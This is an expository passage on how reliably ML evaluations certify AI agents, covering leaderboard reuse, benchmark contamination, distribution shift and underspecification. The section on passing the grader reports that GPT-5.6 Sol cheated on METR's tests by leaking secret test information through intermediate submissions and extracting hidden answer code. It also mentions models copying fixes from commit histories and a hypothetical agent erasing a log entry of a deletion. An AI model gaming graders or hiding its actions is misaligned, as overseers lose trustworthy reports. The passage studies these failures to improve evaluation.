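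Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for competitions, restricts feedback in a simpler way. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.1 a contestant can see at most about ten improvements, however often she submits. From most submissions she learns only that they did not beat her previous best by the margin. With a suitable margin, the error of the displayed best score after k submissions on a test set of n examples is of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which rises only slowly with k.

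In an experiment with 4,000 secret labels, coin-tossing produced a large false gain under the ordinary scoring of Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, but only a small one under the Ladder. Yet for 3,000 tasks and 1,000 submissions, the theorem guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 24 percentage points of the true score. The Ladder also gives no estimate for submissions that fail to improve, and a contestant can collect more feedback by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves a bound in which the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

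### What reuse did to real benchmarks

Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same public tests for years, so there was good theoretical reason to expect inflated scores. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new tests for the popular benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing photographs from the same source and period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, so sampling error could explain about one point of its drop.

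The best models lost slightly less accuracy than the weaker ones. If repeated tuning had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of 10.7 points, while AlexNet, a much older network, lost 12.5. The ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet fall to a statistical bias in how the replication controlled for image quality. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained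 unexplained.

Other evidence also suggests that ordinary reuse does less harm than the worst case. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that compared scores on the reused test with scores on fresh data and found little overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models to compare choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, on a separate validation set with choosing them on the test itself. With 30 candidates per run, the average gain from using the test was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of the 24 comparisons in their main analysis. On CIFAR-10, 48% of runs showed no gain, nearly always because both methods picked the same candidate.

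This is partly because models trained for the same benchmark make similar predictions, so a thousand of them have far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck. Blum and Hardt add that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

This is reassuring for choosing the better of two models. But a certificate depends on the score itself, and comparing models cannot reveal inflation that affects them all equally. Image classifiers make errors on several per cent of images, so inflation of half a percentage point matters little for them. The same inflation would be five times the maximum failure rate in the coding agent's certificate.

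### Training on the answers

Language models learn from much of the public internet, including many tests. Researchers use the term "contamination" for test material in training data. It can reduce a test's value more than repeated scoring does, because the model may learn the answers themselves.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited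 problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by giving GPT-5 each problem's solution and having it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one problem from a prompt that contained only the problem's ID number.

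The two faults make each other worse. The tests for one problem call a function named get_annotation, but the problem description never mentions that name. A programmer who fixes the bug correctly will fail unless she chooses the same name, while a model that has memorised the original fix will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled release notes that named the required parameter. The auditors did not estimate how many points memorisation had added to any model's score.

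OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word. It withdrew that advice later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That category is narrower, because broken tasks also include those that are too easy to pass.

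The flaws can lower or raise scores. Overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions make models fail when they deserve to pass. Tests that check too little accept incomplete repairs, which is dangerous for safety because it hides failures. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

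The second audit reported no new search for contamination. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions during the test from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. A model can copy a solution this way without having memorised it.

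### Passing the grader without doing the task

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

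| How METR scored detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated |

All three rows describe the same model, and METR does not consider any of the figures robust. The lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be false. Scoring it as a success counts skill at breaking the test as skill at the task. Leaving cheats out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

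More tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but they would not show which row is right. A test measures how often a system satisfies the grader, which equals how often it does the task only if satisfying the grader requires doing the task. New tasks expose a model that has memorised answers, but a model that is good at finding weaknesses in graders can keep succeeding on new tasks if the graders are equally weak. Training that rewards a model whenever an automatic check passes is a plausible cause of this behaviour, though METR's results do not establish this, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat.

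Even the figure in the first row may be too high, because it counts any cheating that METR missed as honest success. The coding company faces the same problem. If its grader reads a log that the agent can edit, an agent that deletes a file and then removes the log entry for the deletion will have a perfect record.

### Restoring the guarantee

The most direct remedy is to finish the agent first and then test it on new tasks that nobody outside the testing team has seen. The agent is then independent of the tasks again, so the original bound applies. Keeping the tasks private also prevents contamination, but writing them is expensive, and each set is new only the first time it is used.

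Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, even when each attempt uses new tasks. Suppose an outside tester draws 3,000 new tasks each time a company submits a version, and the company keeps submitting versions until one completes every task without a failure. A version that fails one task in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. Over 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the tester can allow 0.25% for each attempt, which raises the requirement to about 6,000 tasks without a failure.

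The tester can use the same 6,000 tasks for all 20 attempts if she reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. A company that reaches its tenth attempt has been told "fail" nine times, whichever tasks she drew. The tasks therefore cannot have influenced the tenth version, and the same reasoning applies to every other version, so all 20 count as fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general result, that b bits of feedback can multiply the chance of error by at most 2 to the power b. The argument no longer holds if the tester also says which tasks the agent failed. Since engineers need that information to improve the agent, the company should keep a second set of tasks for development and never use it for certification.

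Limiting feedback does not fix a weak grader. The tester also needs a grader that the agent cannot read or alter, such as a record of file operations kept on a separate machine, and people who check some of the apparent successes for unexpected methods. A second grader helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. It also matters whether the organisation doing the grading is independent of the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

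Even with these safeguards, a company can fit its agent to the people who write the tests. If it trains the agent on their old tasks, the agent may learn to rely on their habits, such as the link between temporary folders and approval in the earlier example. New tasks by the same writers will not reveal this reliance.

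## When conditions in use differ from the test

A company that finishes an agent and then runs enough tests on it has a sound certificate for the test distribution, but its users will send tasks from a different one. How far the certificate still applies depends on how the tasks differ and on what the company knows about the difference.

### A known change in the mix of tasks

In the simplest case, only the proportions of different tasks change. Suppose requests to clean up a project make up 1% of the tasks in the test and 50% of the tasks in use. Each kind of task still resembles its counterpart in the test, and the standard for an authorised deletion is the same. This is an example of what statisticians call covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the right answer to each input unchanged.

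Importance weighting lets the company reuse its old results by counting each one in proportion to how much more common such tasks are in use. If a task x has probability q(x) in the test distribution and p(x) in the deployment distribution, its weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The failure rate in use is then a weighted average over the test distribution:

R_use(f) = E_q[w(x) · L(y, f(x))]

A clean-up request has a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and any other task has a weight of 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. The weighted average is correct in expectation, but half the total weight falls on the roughly 30 clean-up requests among the 3,000 tests. One failure on a clean-up request would raise the estimated failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a hundred times as much as one failure on any other task.

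The mean square of the weights, also called their second moment, measures this loss of precision:

E_q[w²] = 0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505² ≈ 25.25

A loss between 0 and 1 has a mean square of at most 1, but the weighted loss can have a mean square of up to 25.25. The number of tests needed for a given margin of error grows in proportion to the mean square, so the 3,000 tests are about as informative as 3,000/25.25, or 119, tasks drawn directly from use.

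That figure describes the precision of an average, and it is too optimistic when the test found no failures. The bound on the test distribution is about 0.1%, but in the worst case all the failures are on clean-up requests, which are 50 times as common in use as in the test. The bound for deployment is therefore about 5%, about the same as 60 tasks drawn from use with no failures would give. This means the test result is consistent with up to 50,000 unauthorised deletions a day, rather than 1,000.

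Importance weighting also needs overlap: every kind of task that occurs in use must have some chance of appearing in the test. If a kind of task has no chance of appearing, calculating its weight requires division by zero, and there are no results to weight. The tasks in the earlier table involving temporary files that users wanted to keep were of this kind. Very small overlap is nearly as bad. If a kind of task makes up one in 10,000 tests and 1% of use, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests will include none of them. The weighted average will then be the same as if the agent never failed on such tasks.

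The company can calculate weights easily if it can sort tasks into a few types and count them. It then has to assume that tasks of one type are alike in the test and in use, which would be false if the clean-up tests all involved small projects and the real requests involved shared servers. For finer distinctions, it could train a classifier to tell test tasks from real ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a task a 90% probability of being real, the estimated weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so an error in that probability makes the weight wrong too.

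If the company knows the mix in advance, it does better to make half of its test tasks clean-up requests. Every weight is then 1, and no failures in 3,000 tasks again gives a bound of 0.1%.

### One test for several environments

A company may sell the same agent to many customers, each with a different mix of tasks. Wu and colleagues ask how many tests an evaluator needs to estimate a fixed model's failure rate to within a margin ε in all m such environments. If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator has to test each one separately, and the number of tests grows in proportion to m/ε². Wu and colleagues prove this by giving every environment a single input that occurs nowhere else, so that testing one gives no information about another.

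When environments overlap, one pool of tests can serve them all. The evaluator chooses a single distribution q, draws every test from it, and reweights the results for each environment in turn. The cost depends on how far q is from each environment's distribution p, as measured by the χ² divergence:

χ²(p‖q) = E_q[(p/q − 1)²]

The χ²-divergence between p and q is the second moment of the weights minus 1, so it is zero when p and q are identical and 24.25 in the clean-up example. The χ²-radius V of a set of environments is the largest divergence between any of them and q, when the evaluator chooses q to make that largest divergence as small as possible.

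Suppose clean-up requests make up 1% of one customer's tasks and 50% of another's. If q is the first customer's distribution, the second moment is 25.25 for the other customer. If clean-up requests make up 25.5% of the tests, the second moment is about 1.32 for both customers, so V is about 0.32. By this measure, 3,000 tests are then equivalent to about 2,280 drawn from either customer's own distribution, compared with 119 for the second customer when q is the first customer's distribution.

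To turn the weights into a guarantee, Wu and colleagues divide the results into blocks, compute a weighted average for each block, and take the median of those averages. A few failures with large weights can distort the averages of some blocks but will seldom move the median far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all m environments are within ε of the truth if the number of tests is of order

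(1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε²

The number of environments appears only inside a logarithm. If V stays the same and δ is 0.05, increasing the number of environments from 10 to 1,000 less than doubles the number of tests. Wu and colleagues also prove that the logarithm is unavoidable, even when V is at most 1.

They prove a matching lower bound for evaluators who draw all their tests from one fixed distribution q. They construct two hypothetical models whose failure rates in the hardest environment differ by 2ε, but whose results on tasks from q look almost the same. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of V/ε² tests. The proof requires a stronger kind of overlap, which limits how much more common any environment can make a task than q does. The largest allowed ratio is of order S/ε, where S is the largest second moment.

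An example shows why they need some such condition. Suppose ε is 0.01, and one environment differs from q only in how often it includes one kind of task, which makes up one in 1,000 of its tasks but one in a billion under q. The evaluator can ignore these tasks, because they can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. Yet the χ² divergence is about 1,000, which would suggest that she needs a thousand times as many tests. Wu and colleagues extend the lower bound to evaluators who choose each test based on earlier results, under a similar condition. They leave open whether any version of the bound holds without such a condition.

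The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows every environment's distribution, which a company with new customers does not. It is also poorly suited to rare failures, because each block in the proof has at least 8(1 + V)/ε² tests, which is over 8 million for a margin ε of one in 1,000. In simple cases, far fewer tests can be enough if the agent never fails. If it completes 1,500 clean-up requests and 1,500 other tasks without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails at most 0.2% of the time on each type, and therefore on any mix of the two.

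### Real tasks that nobody has graded

Soon after launch, the company will have plenty of real tasks but few verdicts on how the agent handled them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that uses such ungraded data. It applies to rules that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to delete the file in each of the one-file tasks described earlier. Let H be a set of rules with VC dimension d, and suppose the company has m ungraded tasks from the test distribution and m from use. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

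R_use(h) ≤ R_test(h) + ½D̂ + 4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) + λ

| Term | What it measures | What the company needs to know it |
|---|---|---|
| R_test(h) | The rule's failure rate on the test distribution | Graded test tasks |
| ½D̂ | How much the rate of disagreement between two rules in H can differ between the two samples, taking the pair with the largest difference | Ungraded tasks from the test and from use |
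| Square-root term | An allowance for error in estimating that difference from samples | The VC dimension and the number of ungraded tasks |
| λ | The failure rate on the test plus the failure rate in use, for the rule in H with the lowest total | Graded tasks from the test and from use |

The proof compares h with h*, the rule in H with the lowest total. On a real task, h can fail only if h* fails or the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree in use is at most their rate on the test distribution, plus the largest difference between the two distributions in how often any pair of rules in H disagrees. On the test distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them fails. Combining these limits gives the bound.

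In the earlier table of files, the learned and intended rules never disagreed in the test but disagreed on 1% of the tasks in use. If H contains only these two rules, the difference ½D̂ is 1%. The intended rule never fails, so λ is zero. Leaving aside sampling error, the bound is 1%, which equals the agent's failure rate. The company could have found the danger without grading any results, by checking how often real users want to keep temporary files.

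λ covers cases that we cannot detect from ungraded data. Suppose that in 4% of tasks the user writes "tidy up the project". The test graders treat this as permission to delete old drafts, but customers want to keep them. The tasks look identical in both settings, so D̂ is zero. But any rule that satisfies the graders on these tasks will fail the customers, so λ is at least 4%. An agent with a perfect test record would make 40,000 unauthorised deletions a day.

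The company has to grade real tasks to find λ. Once it has graded enough, it can use them as an ordinary held-out test and no longer needs the bound. Ben-David and colleagues developed the bound for training, where λ is an assumption about whether data from one setting can help in another at all. Importance weighting avoids λ by assuming that the right answers are the same in both settings, but the wording about tidying up breaks that assumption too.

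Even the terms that need no graded real tasks are demanding. A company can estimate D̂ by training a classifier, built from disagreements between rules in H, to tell test tasks from real ones. If the best such classifier is right 51% of the time on equal numbers of each, the bound rises by two percentage points. For the bound to rise by no more than 0.1 points, the best classifier must be right at most 50.05% of the time. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most useful sets of rules, and a weaker one makes the distributions look more alike than they are.

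The allowance for sampling error is even larger. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million ungraded tasks from each setting, it is 0.68, so the upper bound on the failure rate would be 68% even if every other term were zero. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. The bound shows which differences between test and use matter, but it cannot certify the coding agent.

### How well accuracy carries over in practice

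Bounds like this one hold for the worst pair of rules and the worst kind of change. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured what usually happens instead. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on image classification, and tested each on fresh data from the training distribution and on data from a different one. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many kinds of change, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

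The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for.

| Original data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | A re-creation of the same test | 0.997 |
| ImageNet images | A re-creation of the same test | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the rest |
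| CIFAR-10 images | The same images with random noise added | 0.44 |

Accuracy on the new data was usually lower, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of original training data almost always kept it on the same line relating test accuracy to accuracy on the new data. Ben-David-style bounds cannot explain this pattern, because they allow performance in use to be predicted only when it is close to test performance. If the company's earlier agents followed such a line, the company could fit it by grading those agents on real tasks, then predict a new agent's performance from its test score alone.

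Miller and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why lines appear. Two classes of inputs form round clouds in a high-dimensional space. The change in conditions rescales the distance between the clouds, alters their spread, and shifts their centres in a random direction. If that direction is independent of the classifier, it is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses, so the shift does little harm. On the probit scale, the new accuracy is then nearly a constant multiple of the old one, and the deviation from that multiple shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions.

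In one of their simulations, the constant is 0.7. At that value, a model with 90% accuracy would fall to about 81.5%, nearly doubling its failures, and a model with 99.9% accuracy would fall to about 98.5%, a fifteenfold rise in failures. A line that fits very well can therefore still predict that rare failures become much more common.

The assumption of independence matters more for safety. Miller and colleagues note that the line can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the change. It can also break down without an adversary if the change happens to affect something the model relies on, such as the folder in the earlier example.

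They found clear exceptions in their own data. In one set of breast-tissue images, models had to detect tumours in samples from a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one, so an assessor could tell almost nothing from the test score about which models would work there. For the images with random noise, they traced much of the problem to the structure of the noise. When they used noise whose variation matched that of the original images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

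*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a company a way to check whether its agents follow a line before it grades any real tasks. The method compares pairs of models and records how often they give the same answer, which requires no graded data. Where accuracies followed a line with an R² of at least 0.95, the rates of agreement followed a line with the same slope and intercept. Where accuracies correlated weakly, as they did for the tissue images, so did agreement. A company could therefore estimate accuracy from agreement when the agreement rates fit a line well, and distrust the estimate when they fit poorly.

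This method is weaker when models rely on the same spurious correlation, which means they use a feature that goes with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relationship between accuracies then bends into a moon shape, and the models agree more than their accuracy warrants. They agree because they make the same mistakes. For example, several agents that all judged files by their folders would agree perfectly on which files to delete, even when they were wrong.

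Later work found that the line also fails in more realistic settings. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which models with better scores on the original distribution did worse on the new one. In those cases, a developer who chooses models by their original scores will miss the best ones for the new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one cause. Errors in the training labels, combined with irrelevant features that a model can use to fit those errors, can be enough to make the correlation negative. For a linear model, they prove a lower bound on the error under the new conditions.

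The choice of benchmarks may also have made the line look more common than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks omit the changes that would expose harmful shortcuts. If a benchmark's new data preserve the link between folder and approval, a model that relies on the link will stay on the line, but that result does not show that the model would stay there if the link broke.

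Averages can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a positive correlation between models' accuracy in one setting and in another can hold over a whole dataset but disappear within coherent parts of it. MIT LIDS's account of the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, reports that some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, although average performance there looked good.

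The line can still help a company predict average performance under a familiar kind of change. It is weak support for a certificate about rare failures, because the evidence for it comes mainly from image classifiers that fail on several per cent of inputs, and it is least reliable when a change breaks a shortcut the model relies on.

### Testing on requirements held out from training

These methods all measure how often the system meets a single standard of success on new inputs. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes sampling the standards as well. Developers write many specific requirements, train a system on some of them and test it on others. The framework is called Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory in which a learner must, with high probability, achieve close to the lowest possible error.

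Each requirement, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a proxy, consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples, and a threshold for the average loss. For the coding agent, one requirement might be that it deletes a wanted file in at most one in 1,000 clean-up requests. Another might be that it overwrites a colleague's changes in at most one in 1,000 tasks that combine two versions of a project. Under the framework's assumptions, the developers draw their requirements at random from a population of such requirements.

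This arrangement has two advantages over a single average. A rare hazard can have its own requirement, so testers examine it even if it seldom occurs in ordinary use. And once an agent meets a threshold, further improvement doesn't count, so excellent results on routine tasks cannot make up for dangerous ones elsewhere. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate the problem with averages using a self-driving car trained to imitate people. The car can improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people drive on wide, empty roads, even while it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards.

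To test a finished system h, they measure how far its expected loss r on each requirement exceeds the threshold τ, counting the excess as zero if it meets the threshold. They square the excess and average it over requirements:

R(h) = E[max(r − τ, 0)²]

The "mis-alignment gap" is this average over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the requirements used in training. A large positive gap means success in training overstates how well the system meets requirements in general.

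Their Theorem 1 states how much testing is enough to estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester draws N new requirements, draws N times from the training requirements with repeats allowed, and runs k new examples for each draw, where

N = ⌈8 ln(4/δ)/ε²⌉ and k = ⌈1/ε⌉

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, she needs 3,506 new requirements and ten examples for each draw, or 70,120 examples in total. Ten examples give only a rough estimate for any one requirement, but most of the random error cancels over thousands of requirements. Squaring leaves a small upward bias, provably at most 1/(4k), because chance can push an observed loss above the threshold even when the true loss is not above it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that reduces the total number of examples from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε², and they prove that no method can improve on that order in general.

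The 0.1 in this calculation is the permitted error in the difference between two averages of squared excesses, not a failure rate. Suppose the agent meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 30 percentage points on every new one. The gap between the averages is 0.3², or 0.09, so an estimate of zero would be within the permitted error. If the agent exceeded every new threshold by one percentage point, the gap would be only 0.0001, and measuring it to that precision with this method would take about 3.5 billion new requirements. A small gap also doesn't show by itself that the agent performs well, because an agent that does equally badly on old and new requirements has a gap of zero.

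Another of their theorems gives something closer to a certificate. The tester draws 2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements and runs ln 2/(2γ²) examples on each, rounding both numbers up. If the agent's observed average loss is within the threshold on every requirement drawn, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the agent's true average loss exceeds the threshold by more than a margin γ on at most a fraction ε of requirements. With 95% confidence, ε = 10% and γ = 1 percentage point, this takes 60 requirements with 3,466 examples each, or about 208,000 examples in total.

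If the failure thresholds are one in 1,000, that certificate would still allow the agent to fail up to 1.1% of the time on most requirements and any share of the time on one in ten. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points raises the total to about 21 million examples.

Both theorems, like a held-out test on tasks, apply only to a system finished before the evaluation and cover only the population from which the tester draws the requirements. If the people who write the requirements overlook a case, such as valuable files in temporary folders, neither the training requirements nor the new ones will include it. Success on all 3,506 new requirements would then be evidence that the system meets the writers' idea of good behaviour. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements would also meet the theorem's conditions while covering little of what users want.

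Drawing at random from a population of requirements is difficult because nobody has a complete list. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI system to generate requirements from a description of the intended behaviour. A fixed generator with independent randomness would define the distribution exactly, but it could miss the same cases as the agent it tests, especially if both were trained on similar data. A generator that adapted its requirements to the agent's failures might uncover more of the cases that matter, but the guarantees for a fixed distribution would no longer apply.

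## Why systems with equal scores can follow different rules

In the earlier table, one agent checked a file's folder instead of the user's approval. It passed every test, and more tests from the same source would not have exposed this rule. The company therefore needs to know how readily training produces such rules and whether a different kind of test would reveal them.

### An argument from internal structure

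The argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues that standard testing is not enough, mentioned earlier, has four steps:

1. Many settings of a network's weights perform equally well on the training data.
2. Some of those settings solve the problem in different ways inside the network.
3. These internal differences are the source of differences in how networks generalise beyond the training distribution.
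4. Anyone who cares about behaviour in new conditions must therefore study a model's internal structure as well as its scores.

Several experiments have found networks that score equally on held-out tests but behave differently elsewhere, and one of them also gives some evidence that the networks differ inside. Equal performance on training data is well established too, but it is too weak a basis for the argument, because a network that has merely memorised its training examples matches a good network on them and then fails a held-out test.

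The paper assumes a link between internal structure and generalisation, introducing it with the words "it is our position". Part of this is true by definition, because two deterministic systems that answer the same question differently must compute their answers differently. But two agents that work differently inside may never behave differently. For example, one program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time while another uses a formula, and the two will always agree. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical connection between structure and generalisation remains unclear, and propose a research programme to clarify it.

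If models with equal scores on one distribution can behave differently outside it, then tests from that distribution alone are insufficient to certify how a model generalises. Other behavioural tests could still work, because someone might design a test on which the models' rules give different answers.

### Experiments with equally good models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes underspecification from cases in which the data reward a shortcut. In one shortcut case, a network learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged cancerous. Other networks trained on those images would tend to have the same fault, because relying on the marks improves the test score. When a training procedure is underspecified, a model without the fault can score just as well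 as one with it, and chance determines which one training produces.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D the average number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, but also if β is 0.25 and D is 20 days. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that 4.5% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 48%.

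To look for the same problem in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the initial weights. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave no detectable indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

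This is compatible with the straight-line relationships between old and new accuracy described earlier. Those relationships hold across models whose ordinary scores vary widely. The 50 copies have almost the same ordinary score, so a line would predict almost the same new score for all of them, and they differ in how far they lie from it.

A larger classifier, pretrained on far more images, did better on average, but the variation remained. Thirty copies averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. On images with greatly altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

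The effect also appeared in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. The versions' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera's set had fewer photographs, but that did not easily explain the difference. Two versions gave about equally reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one, so a hospital with that camera could not have chosen between them from the standard results.

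McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, used a test designed to expose a particular shortcut. They fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training data.

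A model can do well on such pairs by predicting that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object change places, since "the nurse called the driver" does not imply "the driver called the nurse". On pairs of this kind, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

So even the best model was far from reliably following the intended rule. On a related test with passive sentences, none of the 100 models scored above 4%. Retraining can't reveal a fault that every run shares, because it only exposes faults that vary between runs.

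McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many weight settings that fit the data equally well, and that small accidents decide which one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises later work that found some support for this in the models' weights. The models that relied on the shortcut and those that handled word order better lay in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low training loss. This links differences in weights to differences in generalisation, but it does not show what rule the models in either basin follow. Researchers still had to test some of the models to learn which basin generalised better.

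### When training consistently picks the wrong rule

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In this original version, the agent starts at the far left of each level, the coin lies at the far right, and only collecting the coin earns a reward. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can test agents on as many new ones as they like.

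Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that reliably reached a coin in levels where it was always at the end. When the coin was moved to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but applies them to the wrong goal.

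*CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which an agent was trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin in random positions, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, and the trained agent's 3.63-point advantage may only reflect its skill at staying alive. On a test like this, an assessor needs to know what an agent following the rival rule would score, or they could mistake a result like 59.13% for partial success.

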